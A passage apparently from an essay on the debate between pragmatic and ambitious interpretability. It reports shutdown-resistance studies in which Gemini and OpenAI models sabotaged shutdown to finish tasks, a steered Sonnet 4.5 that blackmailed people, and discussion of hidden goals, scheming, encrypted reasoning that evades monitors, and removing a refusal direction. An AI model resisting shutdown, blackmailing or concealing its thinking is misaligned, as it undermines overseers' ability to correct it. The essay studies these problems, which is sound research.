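The Google DeepMind team's leading example of simple methods succeeding is its study of models that resist shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish maths problems. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated whether this showed a drive to survive.

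Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch problems one at a time with a command called next_task, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third use, a message warned that using it again would shut down the machine, so Gemini could not both obey and finish the assignment. The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini used the command again immediately, so even pausing to save its work counted as a failure. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

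The researchers read Gemini's reasoning and found that it was trying to complete the assignment, or at least not to lose its progress. The reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence. They also told Gemini to keep using next_task, because it had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept the shutdown.

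| Situation | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. It ended the investigation there, without examining the models' activations. Nanda told Wiblin that this was slightly embarrassing for the more sophisticated techniques. He had wanted to do the study because he thought the danger might be real.

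Ambiguous instructions may not explain shutdown resistance in every model. In Palisade's earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but did not end it. Google DeepMind's researchers also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own in their set-up. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Either the exact wording matters a great deal or something besides ambiguity contributes to the resistance in those models.

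In DeepMind's study, Gemini reasoned that it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, and have long worried about it because it applies to almost any goal. A reader of the study objected that a firm instruction might outweigh the reasoning without removing it, and that nobody could write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model reach its goal. A member of the team replied that narrow reasoning about the task at hand was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader thought that a more capable model would extend the same reasoning to more situations.

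Both accounts fit every number in the table. The experiment shows which instructions remove the behaviour, but not how close the model came to disobeying them, or whether longer training on difficult tasks would make it disobey. A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal what influenced its answer. Nanda described a study in which models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options in a question, such as whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number. The models justified each answer with selected facts and never mentioned the order. He thought it was more useful to ask whether a model could carry out a complicated scheme without revealing it in its reasoning, which is much harder to do.

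### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers stop a program and inspect its state. Without one, a programmer may add lines that print a few values, run the program again and guess. Each run reveals little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks this matters most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be scheming. The shutdown study is a mild example of this problem.

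Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to later systems. Researchers who know why a safety method works can better judge which changes would defeat it. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again. Gao wrote that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

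DeepMind had criticised basic research that lacks clear milestones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* responds with two kinds of measurement. The first replaces a model's activations with the values predicted by a written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. The second is causal scrubbing, the test of interchangeable activations that Redwood Research developed. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest forms of these tests. Gao sees this as room for progress, because researchers can weaken a test until some method passes, improve the methods, and then tighten the test. OpenAI tested its weight-sparse circuits somewhat more strictly than Redwood had tested the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small, though Gao notes that OpenAI's test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

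Gao admits that this creates poor incentives, because a result under a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result under a weak one. He wants researchers to value rigour more highly. But when every method scores zero on a strict test, researchers can't tell which is closest to success, so in practice they must rely on weaker tests, which can mislead them. Gao's milestones, though real, therefore need as much scrutiny as DeepMind's proxy tasks. Geng and colleagues found that a common faithfulness score was often higher for the circuit that did worse on new prompts.

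### How much one person could understand

One reader asked Gao what full understanding would mean. The reader thought it impossible if it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no human mind could hold it all. Even with plenty of time for each question, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could overturn an answer to be certain of it.

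A weaker aim would be to give answers that are not certain but are more reliable than pragmatic methods can provide. The reader had once been more hopeful about this, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer had made it difficult in practice. The reader also wondered why this aim should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The disagreement was narrower than it sounds, since the reader still liked most of the ambitious research and thought much of it was more likely than pragmatic work to apply to future systems.

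Another participant defended the weaker aim by considering how people would use the results. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then select or train models to reduce it. This also favours models that hide the signal, so each method is useful only up to a point. A deeper explanation might let researchers correct the cause instead, and might be harder for a model to evade. The participant considered ambitious research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

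This gives the weaker aim a purpose of its own, even if nobody ever reaches full understanding. But it doesn't show that a deeper explanation would still work if an AI concealed its thinking. A third participant raised the possibility of an AI that encrypts its thoughts, so that nobody could read them from its outputs alone. An explanation of that AI would have to include the encryption. That could be difficult, since existing networks are already hard to understand even though nobody designed them to be.

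A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether separate explanations might each work for a small range of inputs without combining into a single explanation of the model. Anthropic's attribution graphs are already like this, since each is valid for one prompt. A complete collection would cover the known cases but might not explain how the model handles an input nobody had thought to include.

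### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that researchers can do well on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector might catch every model that writes "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. The team advised researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when necessary.

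That advice helps only with failures that someone can foresee. One commenter gave the example of prefilling, in which a researcher makes a model continue an answer that begins with words such as "My secret plan is". This can work well on current models, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. The commenter suggested training a model to expect prefilling, then comparing prefilling with methods that use the model's internals. The result might be the opposite of that from a test on ordinary models. DeepMind generally prefers studying natural behaviour to studying artificial model organisms, because organisms may have quirks that real models lack. A member of the team accepted using an organism to test a specific future problem, but doubted that open-ended exploration of one would reveal much.

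Proxy tasks may also reward controlling a model without understanding it. After reading about the Sonnet 4.5 audit, another commenter asked why Anthropic couldn't steer the model in everyday use to believe it was being tested, since it had behaved perfectly in the tests. If the only measure were misaligned actions on those tests, this steering would count as a complete success. But nobody would know why it worked or what would happen if a later model responded differently.

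The 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* develops this complaint. It distinguishes what researchers learn about a model from how much they improve a chosen metric. The post argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but compete on the metric against simpler methods that skip this work. Over time, the field keeps the methods that score best, whether or not they explain anything. The post's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which can describe thoughts that the model never had and don't show which part of an activation led to a claim. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

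The danger is real, but a proxy task can also test understanding directly, as when blinded teams had to find a model's hidden goal. Some tasks test a prediction. If a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and it does. DeepMind also put less weight on beating simpler methods when a project's purpose is to explain something. And the autoencoders helped AI agents find a hidden goal more often than other tools did, so they have not failed on both counts. The complaint is stronger against the DeepMind team's view that interpretability has so far contributed mostly methods to safety, and that what researchers learn about a particular model seldom matters directly. Researchers who believed this would have little reason to pursue an explanation once a method worked.

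### Curiosity and practical value

Jack Lindsey, who leads a five-person team at Anthropic, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind's post, which he helped with, describes his approach as taking an interesting question and trying many things until he finds an explanation. The Sonnet 4.5 audit began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more often. Setting out to maximise blackmail would have made little sense, because the rate was informative only if nobody had tuned the vectors to raise it.

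In a project that Christina Lu led under Lindsey, researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "assistant" character is. They found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to represent it. They arrived at a measurable question only after this finding, and might have made no progress if they had chosen a task at the start. The question was whether holding that direction at a high value would make a model harder to jailbreak.

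DeepMind's team agreed that this approach had been unusually successful, but attributed the success to good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration may turn up something important. Most researchers lack that access. The team's own members disagreed about how much undirected work the field needs. A commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory before they existed, and that looking for results within ten years discourages such discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. Historical examples can't settle this, because people forget the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere.

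In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a compromise. They call interpretability work actionable if it guides decisions outside the field that people would not otherwise have made, and they rate it on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. They want methods to compete with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning. At a workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. But Orgad and colleagues don't require every project to have an immediate use, and they accept that circuit research may lay the groundwork for later applications. They also keep a separate test of whether an explanation identifies the right mechanism. For example, if researchers claim to have found the part of a model that compares items when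 it sorts a list, they should be able to use that part to make the model swap two chosen items.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers people who doubt that the field is worthwhile. Some consider networks too complex to explain, and he replies that biologists study systems they did not build and can't inspect nearly as easily. Others see no practical benefits, and he points out that the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for other kinds of language model. These replies make a persuasive case for interpretability in general, but they don't show that anyone can explain a network completely.

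Potts concedes much more on safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit played a part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story for interpretability, and that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, published soon afterwards, is a better example than any he had, though it succeeded through steering rather than a mechanistic explanation.

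### Whether ambitious work can reach frontier models

The most serious difficulty for ambitious interpretability is that its best explanations concern small models. Gao replied that research on small models can still be necessary. For instance, studying an interpretable GPT-1 could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledged that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit justified the attempt.

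This is a reasonable case for continuing the research, but a weak one for relying on it. OpenAI's sparse models are too expensive to replace ordinary ones, and ARC could not fully explain even a tiny network. Even an explanation that looks complete can turn out not to be. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on the rules of mathematical groups, such as the rules for combining rearrangements of objects. Researchers published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another team called the explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete.

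Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, drew a harsher conclusion in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. He thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable, and blamed the safety community for deferring too much to Chris Olah. That criticism of the community has little bearing on whether the goal is achievable. His substantive argument, which he, Zou and their colleagues had made in 2023, is that circuits explain simple mechanisms but may never fully account for complex ones. DeepMind's change of course fits that prediction, though the team would not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with enough time and investment.

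Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was far more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that the company aimed to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

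Amodei's goal has something in common with both sides. He measures success by problems found, as DeepMind would, but he expected much of the progress to come from tracing circuits. The evidence from 2026 suggests the goal remains distant. In Anthropic's test, AI agents without access to the training data usually failed to find one model's hidden aim, even with the best tool. A single difficult case can't show what share of all problems the company could detect, but a reliable scan would have to succeed much more often.

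### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and their definition helps to show how much of DeepMind's programme is still mechanistic. The first of their four conditions is that the explanation must be about the model itself, meaning the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, not the wider system that samples words or uses tools. It must also refer to things that exist in the network. It must trace the causes of the behaviour step by step, without gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong.

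They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Suppose an explanation predicts the values s₁, s₂, … at successive layers, and the model's actual values are x₁, x₂, …. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same output. Explanatory faithfulness requires

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

for the inputs that the explanation covers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 gives the right answer, 95, so it is behaviourally faithful in this case. It is not faithful in the second sense, because the model combines a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit.

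Google DeepMind's team uses "mechanistic" more loosely, for any work that uses a model's internals, and "interpretability" for work that aims to explain behaviour. It once required work to meet both criteria and now accepts either, which it says is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It classed the Sonnet 4.5 steering as using internals for control rather than understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition excludes still more.

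| Part of DeepMind's programme | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning and editing prompts | No, because it explains the whole system from outside |
| Using a linear probe as a monitor | No, because it relies on a correlation |
| Steering a model against recognising tests | No, because it shows an effect but not the steps that produce it |
| Showing that one direction controls refusal | In part, because it identifies a cause inside the model but not the full chain |
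| Tracing circuits when simpler methods fail | Yes in aim, if the circuit has no important gaps |

The condition about gaps also excludes most of what ambitious researchers have achieved. The name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small leaves the MLPs unexplained, and Anthropic's attribution graphs contain error nodes and fixed attention patterns. The definition therefore describes the goal better than it sorts existing research into two camps.

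Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no explanation is best for every purpose. Following an idea from Dmitry Vaintrob, they argue that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a very precise one. This makes "full understanding" a more reasonable goal than Gao's critic supposed, if researchers state the precision they need. Their argument also supports DeepMind in one respect, because the definition covers only the model, and an explanation of the model may reveal little about a system in which several models cooperate and use tools.

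The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations. The other four concern how models develop during training, how to predict and shape that development, how models might explain themselves, and how to automate interpretability research. The survey compares the two sides of the December dispute as follows.

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
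|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Performance on proxy tasks | Faithfulness, and whether explanations can simulate the model |
| Expected time to impact | Short | Long |
| Ability to scale | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the "high" in the last row depends on ambitious work succeeding. Barez and colleagues recommend pragmatic methods for immediate safety work and ambitious ones for anyone who ultimately wants to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They also warn that requiring complete understanding before a model's release could delay useful applications when partial understanding and good safeguards might be enough. They note that models designed to be interpretable blur the division, because building them means changing engineering practice to pursue the ambitious goal.

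Gao and Nanda both gave Barez and colleagues comments on the survey, but they don't necessarily accept its classification. Nanda responded coolly to Goodfire's work on neurons that autumn, with little sign that he was returning to the older goal.
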